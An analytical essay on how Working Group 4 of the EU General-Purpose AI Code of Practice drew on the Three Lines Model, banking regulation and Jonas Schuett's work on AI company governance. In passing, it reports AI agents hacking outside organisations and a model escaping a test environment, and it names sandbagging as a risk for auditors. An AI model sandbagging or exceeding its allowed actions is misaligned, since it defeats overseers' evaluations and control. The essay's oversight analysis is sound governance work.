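# Working Group 4 of the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and Its Sources in Corporate Governance

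## What Working Group 4 was and how its sources can be traced

Working Group 4 was one of four expert-led groups that drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), a voluntary document that companies can use to show they meet their duties under the European Union's AI Act. The group dealt with governance inside AI developers: who answers for severe risks, who checks that the safeguards work, and how staff can object. Drafting began in October 2024, and the European Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025.

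Few of the group's ideas were new. Banks and internal auditors had used versions of them for decades, and Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), had already adapted several of them to AI companies. The drafters named few of their sources, so it is hard to tell how much they drew on banking, internal auditing or Schuett's work.

### The law behind the Code

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and part of it covers general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies build into their own products. Article 53 requires every provider of such a model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Some models carry systemic risk, the Act's term for a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. Article 55 requires their providers to also evaluate the models, assess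 and mitigate the systemic risks, maintain adequate cybersecurity, and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them.

The Act presumes systemic risk in any model whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic). The drafters wrote in a closing statement, which appears on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. They also warned that the threshold might soon cover far more than the most advanced models.

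Working Group 4 cited Article 55(1) and Recital 114 of the Act as the basis for its first three measures. Article 55 contains nothing about boards, risk committees or auditors. Recital 114, in the Act's preamble, comes closest, listing "accountability and governance processes" as one example of a risk-management policy. The Act therefore gave the group a reason to write governance rules but almost none of their content, which had to come from elsewhere.

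Article 56 provides for codes of practice to supply this kind of detail. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that the Act is a product-safety law and relies heavily on harmonised standards, which are operational rules written by European standards bodies. General-purpose models had no such standards yet, so the drafters described the Code as a bridge until standards arrive.

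### What a signature proves

Companies that have signed the Code are called Signatories. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Signatories can show that they comply with the Act by adhering to the Code, which involves less paperwork and gives them more legal certainty than other routes. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission added that its enforcement for Signatories would focus on whether they adhere to the Code.

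That is a real advantage, but the final text, which Zacherl (2025) republished on an unofficial site in *Code of Practice*, includes an acknowledgement that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". By contrast, the Commission explained in its *Call for Expression of Interest General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) that following a suitable harmonised standard should give a provider a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators start by assuming it complies. Companies may also stay outside the Code and demonstrate compliance by other adequate means. A signature alone is weaker evidence than adherence, since it shows that a company intends to adhere but not whether its board or risk staff do what the Code describes.

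### The four groups and the leaders of the fourth

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) explains at the front how the work was divided among four working groups. Working Group 1 covered transparency and copyright, the only subjects that concern all providers. The other three covered systemic risk: Working Group 2 its identification and assessment, Working Group 3 technical mitigation, and Working Group 4 "governance risk mitigation". BABL AI's *EU AI Office Kicks Off Development of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an early description, more plainly calls Working Group 4's subject internal risk management and governance.

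Thirteen chairs and vice-chairs led the work, three of them in Working Group 4. The group's chair was Marietje Schaake, a Dutch former member of the European Parliament. When she was appointed, she was a fellow at Stanford's Cyber Policy Center and Institute for Human-Centred AI (Euronews, 2024). The vice-chairs were Anka Reuel, a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford, and Markus Anderljung of GovAI. *Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI*, which GovAI submitted to the US standards agency earlier in 2024, lists Anderljung as Head of Policy.

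Anderljung is the visible link to Schuett. They were colleagues at GovAI, and both co-authored *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023), a survey of experts on what AI companies should do. Schuett was neither a chair nor a vice-chair. He may have been among the roughly 1,000 stakeholders in the wider process, but this is not established, because the chairs thanked "hundreds of participants" for the first draft without naming them.

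### Three drafts and a final text

The chairs published their first draft on 14 November 2024, about six weeks after the opening plenary, and called it "light in detail". It had a hierarchy of Measures, Sub-Measures and key performance indicators (KPIs). The KPIs were suggested ways to tell whether a company had met a commitment, and many were still missing. Participants had two weeks to comment.

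They sent 354 written submissions, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), which accompanied the new version on 19 December. Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2024) conceded in *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that they had focused mainly on refining individual provisions and less on making the parts fit together. Working Group 4 met to discuss the draft on 16 January 2025. The third draft followed on 11 March, some weeks late, with 16 commitments on safety and security, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The final version of 10 July has ten, so much of the merging took place in the four months after the last public draft.

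Working Group 4 began with eight measures, numbered 15 to 22. The table traces each one by subject into the final Safety and Security chapter. "Framework" here means the Safety and Security Framework, the document in which a Signatory sets out how it assesses and reduces systemic risk.

| First draft, November 2024 | Where the subject sits in the final Code |
|---|---|
| 15. Systemic risk ownership | Commitment 8, on allocating responsibility |
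| 16. Adherence and adequacy assessment | Commitment 1, as assessments of the Framework |
| 17. Independent expert assessments | Commitment 3, with the evaluation of models |
| 18. Serious incident reporting | Commitment 9 |
| 19. Whistleblowing protections | Commitment 8, within risk culture |
| 20. Notifications | Commitments 1 and 7, for the Framework and the reports on each model |
| 21. Documentation | Commitment 10 |
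| 22. Public transparency | Commitment 10 |

Five of the eight subjects ended up in Commitments 8 to 10, so these are the best place to look for the group's work. Commitment 8 matters most for tracing its origins. Signatories commit to defining responsibilities for systemic risk "across all levels of the organisation", giving the people responsible appropriate resources, and promoting a healthy risk culture. In the matching measure of November 2024, Signatories already committed to "adequate ownership" of systemic risk at all levels of the organisation, but its two sub-measures covered only responsibility and resources at executive and board level. Risk culture did not appear among the eight measures.

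The first draft put the governance measures under their own heading, but the title page of the final chapter names all nine chairs and vice-chairs of Working Groups 2, 3 and 4 without indicating who wrote what (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*). Attributing a passage in the final text to Working Group 4 is therefore an inference from its subject and its origins in the drafts.

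### Signatories and enforcement

Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. The Commission now lists 21 full Signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the governance commitments. Meta has not signed, as Soares (2026) noted in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Many companies on the list are small firms without a frontier model, so the governance commitments matter in practice for only a handful of them.

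The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information and documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order corrective measures. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

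The AI Office used the first of these powers within weeks. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that on 24 August the office sent formal requests for information to model providers, with additional questions on Article 55 for those with systemic-risk models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed to Euractiv that this was the first use of the new powers and that the questions covered security and safety as well as copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

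By mid-October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). It is unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment. In the Code's first safety recital, Signatories accept that they should manage risk throughout a model's life, including development before it reaches the market. This may make it awkward for a Signatory to argue that testing lies outside its commitments, but the recital cannot extend the Act itself.

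The AI Office's staffing is another limit. In July 2025 the chairs and vice-chairs supported a call for 100 staff in its safety unit. A year later, Soares reported, the safety team had 38 people and the regulation and compliance team 34. Checking whether a company's internal lines of responsibility work as described takes a lot of staff time, so a shortage of staff probably affects the governance commitments more than those that can be checked by inspecting a document.

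### What the drafters said about their sources

The chairs described their sources in very general terms. In the opening statement of the first draft, they wrote that they had been informed by "the evolving literature on AI Governance", international approaches, earlier EU codes such as the one on disinformation, and the experience of working group members. In the conclusion, they were a little more specific, mentioning a preliminary review of best practices, nearly 430 submissions to a consultation, a workshop with providers, and three international texts: the G7 Code of Conduct, the Bletchley Declaration and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They ranked the AI Act above all of these.

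No scholar of corporate governance appears in that account, and neither does the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body. The eight governance measures refer only to the AI Act and the EU directive on whistleblowers.

One of the texts the chairs named is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which AI companies first signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Companies that sign the Commitments undertake to assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources for managing severe risks. Measure 15 of the first draft also pairs responsibility with resources, so there is no need to look for an academic source for that pairing.

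### Four grades of evidence

Four kinds of evidence can connect a passage in the Code with an earlier work, and they carry very different weight.

A citation in one of the drafts is the best evidence of a source, because the drafters themselves state the connection. But a citation doesn't prove where an idea came from, since authors sometimes cite a work to support an idea they had already found elsewhere.

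Shared wording is also good evidence if it is distinctive. The first draft suggested "establishing a risk committee" as a way a company might oversee systemic risk at board level. Schuett has written about board risk committees at AI companies, but the phrase isn't distinctive enough to link the draft to that work. EU banking law already requires significant banks to have a risk committee, so anyone with a background in finance or company law could have written it.

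Shared structure means that two texts divide a problem in the same way, with the same roles and the same relations between them. It can survive complete rewording, which makes it useful for tracing the sources of a text that went through three drafts and hundreds of comments. But it is also easier to arrive at independently, since most large organisations separate doing a job from checking it.

Shared people are the weakest evidence of a source. Anderljung's post at GovAI shows that Schuett's work could easily have reached the group, but not whether it did. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) is a survey of mitigations for systemic risk whose authors include Rishi Bommasani, a vice-chair of Working Group 1, and Noemi Dreksler of GovAI. According to a note on its first page, the work began before Bommasani's involvement in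 the Code and is "entirely unrelated" to it. Without that note, the survey would look like a background study for the drafters, because it also bears the same date as the Code's first draft. The note does not rule out that Bommasani learned something from the survey and used it later, but shared authors alone are not enough to show that a paper was a source.

### The common-ancestor problem

Even a close match between Schuett's work and the Code may not mean that the drafters drew on him. His best-known proposal in this area applies the Three Lines Model to AI companies. The model, from the Institute of Internal Auditors, divides risk work among those who run the business, those who support and challenge them, and internal audit. It was already an established risk-management framework when Schuett took it up, so if the Code has a similar division, the drafters could have taken it from him,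 from the Institute, or from the banking supervisors who have long used it.

Scholars who trace how old manuscripts were copied face the same difficulty. Two copies that share the correct text may both derive from the same original, but a shared peculiarity that the original lacked suggests that one scribe copied the other. Similarly, a feature common to Schuett and the Code is evidence of his influence only to the extent that it is more likely if the drafters used Schuett than if they used the Institute's own documents. Anything already in those documents is about equally likely either way, so it is almost no evidence of his influence. Details absent from the Institute's model can be evidence that the drafters used Schuett, but only after checking that neither banking rules nor the Seoul commitments contain them.

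The test is better at supporting Schuett's influence than at ruling it out. If one drafter learned of the Three Lines Model from one of Schuett's papers and another from an auditing handbook, and both wrote down only its standard features, their texts would be indistinguishable. Company lawyers and auditors who commented on the drafts could also have supplied the same vocabulary. Failure to find Schuett's particular details in the Code therefore leaves his influence unproven but does not rule it out.

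## Dividing responsibility for risk: the three lines

The Three Lines Model divides risk management among three groups inside an organisation. The first line runs the business and manages the risks it creates. The second line provides expertise on risk, and monitors and challenges the first line's work. The third line is internal audit, which is independent of management and tells the board whether the other two lines are doing their jobs. In a bank, for example, loan officers decide whom to lend to, a credit-risk department sets limits and questions large loans, and internal auditors check whether the limits work and whether staff follow them.

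The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) describes the current version of the model in a position paper, *The IIA's Three Lines Model*. The model has four actors: the governing body (usually the board), management, internal audit, and outside assurance providers such as external auditors. Management includes the first and second lines. The board gives management authority and resources, and it oversees internal audit. Management and internal audit both report to the board, and they coordinate to avoid overlaps and gaps in their work.

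The lines are roles rather than departments, so one team or person may hold both first-line and second-line roles. But responsibility for managing risk always stays with the first line, however large the risk department becomes. The second line is never fully independent, because its advice feeds into management's decisions. A Chief Risk Officer often leads the second line, supporting and monitoring risk management without running the business lines that create the risk. The IIA accepts that this executive may report directly to the board, and notes that the law requires such arrangements at some regulated financial institutions.

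### From bank supervision to internal auditing

The model's origins are obscure. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2023) mentions theories that it came from the military, sport or quality control. In 1999 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, suggested a similar approach to overseeing risk. The first explicit mention was probably in 2003, in either a report by the UK's Financial Services Authority or a paper by Roman Kräussl.

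The model became popular after the 2007–2008 financial crisis, which widespread risk management failures had helped cause. Regulators began paying more attention to Chief Risk Officers and board risk committees. They also started to recommend the three lines. Schuett cites guidance from the Basel Committee in 2012 and the European Banking Authority in 2021. The IIA published its own version, the "three lines of defense", in 2013.

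IIA (2020) dropped "defense" from the name on the grounds that decisions about risk are as much about seizing opportunities as about protection. The Journal of Accountancy's *3 lines of defense model for risk management gets major update* describes the earlier lines as management control, the monitoring of risks and controls, and independent assurance. The 2020 version also defines the board's role and how everyone works together. The IIA replaced the position paper with a new statement in July 2026, a year too late to influence the Code.

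EU banking guidance recommended the three lines before the AI Act became law, so it is a possible source alongside Schuett and the IIA.

### Schuett's version for AI companies

Schuett's preprint, *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), appeared almost two years before the drafting began. Schuett started from the problem that AI companies often leave it unclear whether the researchers, the lawyers or the governance team are responsible for risk. Earlier proposals to use the three lines model for AI were brief. For instance, NIST, the US standards agency, suggested it in a playbook but did not explain how to implement it.

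Schuett's first line consists of the people who do research and build products. The lowest level of responsibility lies with the senior researchers who lead individual projects at a research lab, or with the managers of individual AI products at a big technology company. Managers of broader areas, such as reinforcement learning or gaming, are above them, and the chief technology officer or chief scientific officer is at the top. Schuett advises against splitting this top responsibility between several executives, since that can dilute it.

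These people identify risks, estimate how likely and how severe they are, and reduce them, for example by further training the model or by restricting access to it. They also keep the board informed.

The second line consists mainly of a risk management team under a Chief Risk Officer, and a legal and compliance team under a chief compliance or legal officer. These teams write policies and templates, train staff, advise on specialist questions such as how to test for dangerous capabilities, and check whether the first line's practices work. Lawyers who decide how the company complies, instead of only advising on it, belong to the first line. Schuett argues that companies should generally avoid giving second-line duties to their technical safety, ethics, policy or governance teams, which rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management.

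A chief audit executive leads the third line, internal audit. Schuett argues that the model can expose gaps, such as a risk that two teams each assume the other is handling. He also expects internal audit to find practices that seem sound as written but fail in use, which he considers one of the best arguments for the model. Internal audit can also give the board information that does not come from the executives the board oversees.

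In a footnote to *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), Schuett also applied the three lines model to the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, which are separate from its rules for general-purpose models. He has also suggested that future harmonised standards should include the three lines model. The Code is meant to be used until such standards are in place, so it would have been natural for the idea to appear there even without his help.

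### How the model entered the drafts and lost its name

The first draft, published by the European Commission, was less specific. Its Measure 15 covered only executives and the board. It did not separate executives who create the risk from those who monitor it, so one person could have done both. The drafters left open whether the rules should vary with company size and whether to add more examples.

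A month later, Oliver and colleagues added the missing separation. Their Commitment 14 distinguished the parts of a company whose core business may produce systemic risk from those that oversee, implement and support the assessment and mitigation of that risk, and from those that provide independent assurance. Two of the KPIs named the Three Lines Model. Under KPI 14.1, companies larger than small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) would appoint a Chief Risk Officer or equivalent, with a well-staffed risk function. Under KPI 14.2, they would make part of the board responsible for oversight, with support from internal audit.

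Both KPIs cite "Institute of Internal Auditors, 2024", but the linked file's URL includes the date July 2020. The paper takes definitions from the IIA's Global Internal Audit Standards, so it is probably a later revision of the 2020 text, which would explain the 2024 date in the citation.

The drafters named the IIA as their source for the division of roles. They also said they had added new KPIs in response to stakeholders who wanted stronger oversight, including internal audit. The model may therefore have come from an auditor or a company that commented on the first draft, rather than from any of the group's leaders.

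The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) removed the KPIs but kept the model in another form. Under Measure II.10.1, companies would be presumed to have complied if they either adopted the draft's own arrangement of four roles or followed any one of four outside frameworks: the Three Lines Model, the general risk-management standard ISO 31000, its AI counterpart ISO/IEC 23894, or the "Govern 2" section of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework.

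The NIST option led to a similar approach, because NIST's playbook suggests the three lines or something like them. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends separate management for AI development and testing in its guidance on roles. It cites a 2022 work by Schuett, so some people may have met his ideas through standards guidance without reading him.

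The drafters gave two reasons for the new structure. Some stakeholders had found the second draft too prescriptive, partly because they thought the KPIs were compulsory. Others wanted to know which existing standards would count.

Samwald and colleagues then deleted all four frameworks from the final measure, which no longer names the Three Lines Model but keeps the arrangement of four roles. Following the model no longer creates a presumption of compliance, although under one recital Signatories may still be able to rely on international standards that cover the same subjects.

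### Measure 8.1 compared with Schuett and the IIA

The final Measure 8.1 begins with four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Signatories divide these among the board or another independent body, the executives, operational teams, and any internal or external assurance providers, in a way that suits their structure. The measure ends with a detailed arrangement, and a signatory that adopts it is presumed to have complied. A signatory may organise itself differently, but it would have to show that its own arrangement covers the four responsibilities.

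| Subject | Final Measure 8.1 | IIA | Schuett |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or other independent body | The board, with committees as needed | The board, with risk and audit committees |
| Ownership | Executives who run research or product development | Managers who deliver products and services | Chief technology or scientific officer |
| Delegation below executives | Operational managers for research domains or products | "functional and hierarchical arrangements" | Research leads and product managers |
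| Support and monitoring | An executive who does not run research or products | Specialists, or people who also have first-line roles | Chief Risk Officer, with legal and compliance |
| Assessing risks | The executive for support and monitoring | Testing and analysis can be second-line work | The first line, with help from the second |
| Assurance | A head of internal audit or similar | Internal audit | Chief audit executive |

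Most of the rows do not show which of the two possible sources the drafters used. The four responsibilities can be reconciled with the IIA's three lines, because the IIA says in a footnote that the board's role is logically a line too and was left unnumbered only to avoid confusion. The phrase "support and monitoring" is also close to the IIA's "support, monitoring, and challenge", although the drafters left out "challenge" here.

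The row on delegation is more revealing because the two texts share a phrase. Schuett writes that operational managers are responsible, "often in a cascading responsibility structure". In the final Code, executives assign lower-level responsibilities to "operational managers", and "there may be a cascading responsibility structure". The phrase is absent from Commitment 14 in the second draft and first appears in the third. However, "cascading" is a common management term, so it could have come from another source, such as a banking handbook.

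Schuett and the drafters also both give ownership of risk to the executives in charge of research or product development, and divide it by research area and by product. The drafters' examples are a Head of Research and a Head of Product. Schuett's are a chief scientific officer and a chief technology officer, whose jobs are much the same. The IIA's paper is for organisations of every kind, so there is no reason for it to single out research. Banking guidance is also an unlikely source for dividing responsibility by "specific research domains".

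Schuett thanks Markus Anderljung, one of Working Group 4's two vice-chairs, for comments on the paper, so Anderljung knew this work about a year before the drafting started. This strengthens the case that the passage on ownership draws on Schuett's paper, directly or through someone familiar with it. The link seems likely but remains an inference, because the drafters cited only the IIA for the model.

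Other details of the Code differ from what Schuett proposed. The person responsible for support and monitoring "must not also be responsible" for research, product development or other core business that may produce systemic risk. The IIA lets organisations blend the two kinds of role, and Schuett separates them in his organisation chart but does not make this a strict rule. The Code's ban is closer in spirit to the independence that financial regulators demand. The Code also allows several executives to share ownership of risk, although Schuett had warned against it.

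The final Code differs most clearly from Schuett on who assesses the risks. Schuett gives this task to the first line, with expert help from the second. In the Code, support and monitoring includes "conducting risk assessments", so the task falls to the Chief Risk Officer or an equivalent, such as a "Vice President, Safety & Security Framework". This wording was added in the four months after the third draft, and the drafters published no reason for it alongside the measure.

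A good argument for the change is that a research head who wants to release a model has an incentive to judge it safe. But the change also has the Chief Risk Officer monitoring a process while carrying out a large part of it, which makes internal audit's independent check more important. The research and product heads still manage the assessment process as a whole, so a company has to decide which tasks count as managing an assessment and which as conducting it.

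### An example: 1,000 people and 40 people

Suppose a company with 1,000 employees trains one frontier model and sells access to it through a chatbot and an API. Assume it is too large for the Code's lighter rules for SMEs and small mid-caps (companies somewhat larger than SMEs). A second company has 40 employees and qualifies for those rules. The two companies might allocate the roles as follows.

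| Role | Company of 1,000 | Company of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | The board's risk committee | One board member |
| Ownership | Head of Research and Head of Product, then the leads for coding, reasoning and the chatbot | Head of Research, who also runs the product |
| Support and monitoring | Chief Risk Officer with a team of 25 | One executive, such as the chief operating officer |
| Assurance | Head of Internal Audit with a small team | The board, through periodic reviews |

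Late in training, engineers at the larger company notice that the model has become much better at finding flaws in software. The coding lead reports this to the Head of Research. The Chief Risk Officer's team runs the tests and concludes that a novice could use the model to break into a poorly defended network. The Head of Research then decides whether to do more safety training, and the Head of Product decides whether to limit access to vetted customers. These two heads own the risk, even though another team ran the tests.

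Measure 8.1 does not let the Chief Risk Officer veto limits the officer thinks are too weak. It also does not give the officer a reporting line to the board, although Schuett recommends that the officer report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. A company that wants the officer to have influence would have to add that line itself. Internal audit would later check whether everyone had followed the company's Framework and whether its procedures had been adequate.

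Measure 8.2 requires the management body, meaning the people who run the company and those who oversee them, to oversee the allocation of appropriate resources to everyone with a responsibility for systemic risk. These resources include staff, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power. Testing a frontier model may take computing power that the research teams want for training, so a Chief Risk Officer with a budget but no guaranteed access to computing power could not do the job.

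At the smaller company, a single executive can support and monitor the work without a risk department. The lighter rule does not repeat the ban on also running research, so it is unclear whether a founder who leads the research could take this role, and appointing someone else would be safer. The rule on ownership has no lighter version, because even a small company has somebody who decides what to build.

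### Criticisms of the model

Several of the criticisms that Schuett reviews come from banking. Arndorfer and Minto (2015) argued that people in the first line often have the wrong incentives, because companies have tended to reward profit when it conflicts with safety. They also found that second lines were too close to the profit-seekers they monitor and often lacked the skills to challenge them. The quality of internal audit depends on the individuals who do it.

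The skills problem may be worse in AI because the people who can test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities are often researchers whom the research division also wants to hire. The drafters moved risk assessments to the Chief Risk Officer, which at least gave companies a reason to place people with these skills outside the research division.

Another objection is that the model creates a false sense of security, because sharing responsibility among several people can leave nobody responsible. Schuett's design partly addresses this by putting one executive at the top of each chain of responsibility. The Code addresses it less well, since several executives may own the risk together. Information can also fail to pass between the lines, and a risk team may not realise that it sees only what the first line chooses to show it.

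Extra layers of oversight also make a company slower and more bureaucratic. Schuett concedes that overlapping work can waste resources, but argues that for catastrophic risks too much coverage is better than a gap. This argument is convincing for a handful of large developers, but less so for a firm of 40 people.

Schuett replies that the critics have found real shortcomings, but that none of these discredits the model itself. Arndorfer and Minto proposed a fourth line made up of supervisors and external auditors, and others have proposed five "lines of assurance". Schuett answers that more lines could overcomplicate the model and that these alternatives are far less popular. But popularity is a weak defence, since companies may keep a familiar structure simply because their regulators and auditors expect it.

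### Evidence that the model works

Evidence that companies use the model is much better than evidence that it reduces risk. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75 percent said that their organisation followed it. In a 2021 survey of 415 chief audit executives in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, the figure was 88 percent, and 96 percent among financial institutions. These figures probably overstate adoption among companies in general because the respondents all worked in internal audit, so their organisations already had a third line. The 2015 survey also left out people who did not know the model.

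When Schuett reviewed the research in 2023, he found no high-quality study of whether the three lines model helps organisations keep risk at an acceptable level. The closest studies concern internal audit alone. One, a survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany, found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. The sample was small, and the survey measured perceived rather than actual changes in risk. A study of the 500 largest companies in Denmark linked first-line and second-line practices to better financial performance, which is weak evidence about harm to the public.

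Better evidence would be hard to get. Researchers cannot randomly assign companies to different structures, and companies implement the model in such different ways that comparing them reveals little. Past scandals at companies that used the model are some evidence against it, but Schuett points out that those companies may have implemented it badly.

He also doubts that findings from other industries would be of much use to AI companies, because these companies focus on research and their products carry a broader range of risks. He thinks the effect depends mostly on how a company implements the three lines model. If so, the details that the Code leaves to each company, such as whether the Chief Risk Officer can go straight to the board, may matter more than the four roles.

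## Board oversight and independent assurance

A board oversees a company's executives but gets most of its information about the company from them, and its non-executive directors usually work part-time. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, describes this as a principal-agent problem in which the board is legally responsible for overseeing risk, but the executives who take the risks have the information. Executives may tell the board only what they think it wants to hear. For example, an executive keen to release a model could summarise the safety tests favourably without saying anything false.

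Schuett uses OpenAI as a cautionary example. Its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, reportedly because members felt he had withheld important information and lied to them. Some of them had to resign after criticism inside the company and a public outcry. Schuett admits it is hard to tell whether an internal audit function would have changed anything.

### How banks inform their boards

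One of the two main remedies bank supervisors rely on is a risk committee, a small group of directors with time to study risk in detail. The Basel Committee's 2015 governance principles require systemically important banks to have one, with a majority of independent members and a chair who does not also chair the board. At significant EU banks, only non-executives may sit on the committee.

The other remedy is internal audit. The Basel principles make it accountable to the board and independent of the activities it audits. The European Banking Authority's 2021 guidelines also expect the head of internal audit to have direct access to the board. The two remedies depend on each other, since a risk committee without its own source of information can only scrutinize the executives' reports.

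### Where "management body" comes from

The first draft of the Code referred to executives and the board. In the second, Oliver and colleagues adopted the term "management body" to cover both, because they wanted language that would also fit companies without a separate board and executive team. They described the term as established and cited Article 41 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, as an example.

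Article 41 requires very large platforms and search engines to have a compliance function that is independent of their operations. Its head reports directly to the management body and may warn it about risks. The company cannot remove this person without the management body's approval. The management body must also review the company's risk policies at least once a year and devote enough time and resources to managing risk.

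The drafters took the term but left out most of these protections. Measure 8.1 of the final Code, on responsibilities, does not prohibit dismissing a Chief Risk Officer or head of internal audit who reports bad news to the board.

The Digital Services Act does not define "management body", so the Code's definition must come from elsewhere. Samwald and colleagues describe a body appointed under national law that sets the organisation's "strategy, objectives, and overall direction" and oversees and monitors executive decision-making. The EU's 2013 Capital Requirements Directive, which governs banks, defines the term in almost the same words, including the quoted phrase. EU law on investment firms has a similar definition, so the drafters need not have used the banking directive itself. But the wording is so distinctive that it very likely came from financial regulation, even though the drafters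 credited only the Digital Services Act.

### Schuett's case for internal audit

Schuett argues that the board needs two separate reports. The Chief Risk Officer reports on the level of risk, and the head of internal audit tells the board how far it can trust that report. Suppose a Chief Risk Officer reports that a new model poses little danger because it failed a set of hacking tests. An internal auditor would look for weaknesses in the tests:

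- The company may not have tested for some dangerous capabilities at all.
- Results from a laboratory may not predict what the model does in the real world.
- The people who ran the tests may also have built the model, which gives them a reason to play down bad results.
- The model may have hidden its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging.

Internal auditors could also check whether a company follows its own safety framework. Several developers have promised to pause development if their safeguards fall behind their models' capabilities. A pause would be extremely costly, so the people involved have a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are adequate. Schuett suggests that auditors attend meetings, interview staff and review documents to find out whether compliance is only superficial.

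Schuett discusses three limits. The first is that auditors may annoy researchers and executives, and an audit may delay a release. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors would probably still have found flaws that added weeks or months. He replies that rushed releases are expensive too: Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration.

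Capture by management is more serious, because internal audit's main value is its independence. Senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are formally independent. Schuett proposes adding outside checks, such as external auditors, independent red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) and ethics boards. This creates a coordination problem, because a board that receives many unconnected reports can suffer from "assurance fatigue" and miss gaps between them.

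The last limit is a lack of expertise, since internal audit has traditionally focused on finance and few people know both auditing and frontier AI. Schuett recommends both training auditors in AI and training AI governance experts in auditing. Nobody had yet developed an audit method for frontier AI that either group could follow.

Schuett concludes that these limits do not outweigh the benefits. He relies on judgement here, because no frontier developer appeared to have an internal audit function that he could study. He also notes a concern from the literature on external audit that being seen to be audited can matter more to an organisation's legitimacy than the substance of the audit. This concern also applies to the Code, since a company could appoint a head of internal audit mainly to show regulators that it has one.

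### What the GovAI survey adds

Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, asked 92 experts from AI companies, academia and civil society how far they agreed with 50 statements about what leading AI companies should do, and 51 replied. The statements covered board risk committees, chief risk officers and internal audit. But the practices the paper highlighted, each with 98 percent agreement, were risk assessments before deployment, tests for dangerous capabilities, outside audits of models, safety restrictions on use, and red teaming. These concern models and their release more than how a board works.

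The survey is therefore better evidence of support for testing models than for any particular board structure. The survey paper acknowledges that the sample probably missed some leading experts and that the abstract wording of its statements probably increased agreement. Respondents from AI companies agreed with the statements more on average than those from academia and civil society, according to *GovAI*, a forum post about the survey. The post lists board risk committees among the practices that seemed to have more support outside the companies, but its author doubted that the differences were significant.

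The survey paper also concluded that AI companies needed to improve their risk governance. *Unjournal evaluation of towards best practices in AGI safety* summarises two commissioned reviews and is generally positive about the survey, but it includes the objection that this conclusion does not follow from the results. The objection is fair, because a survey of what companies should do cannot show what they already do.

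Vice-chair Markus Anderljung co-authored the paper, so he knew that experts had considered these board practices. The drafts do not cite the paper as a source for the practices.

### From a risk committee to "another suitable independent body"

Sub-Measure 15.2 of the first draft listed a risk committee only as an example of board-level oversight (A&O Shearman, *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI code of practice*, 2024). The table shows how this and related provisions changed in later versions.

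| Subject | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Part of the board, for example a risk or audit committee | A specific board committee | A specific board committee, or one or more other independent bodies |
| Internal audit | Reports directly to the directors responsible for risk | Organisationally independent of the executives | "an internal audit function, or equivalent" |
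| Audit standards | None named | Industry best practice, such as the Institute of Internal Auditors' standards | Activities must be "appropriate" |
| Regular assessment of the Framework | Every six months | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |
| Check on past adherence to the Framework | Six months after a model's release | Removed | Restored |

The entries on oversight and internal audit for the third draft and the final Code come from the detailed arrangement that creates a presumption of compliance.

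The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* clarified that "relevant boards and councils" could play the board's supervisory role where appropriate, so that the rules would suit different sizes and types of organisation. At that stage such a body could receive assurance, but the detailed arrangement still gave oversight to a board committee. In the final version, another body can both provide oversight and receive assurance.

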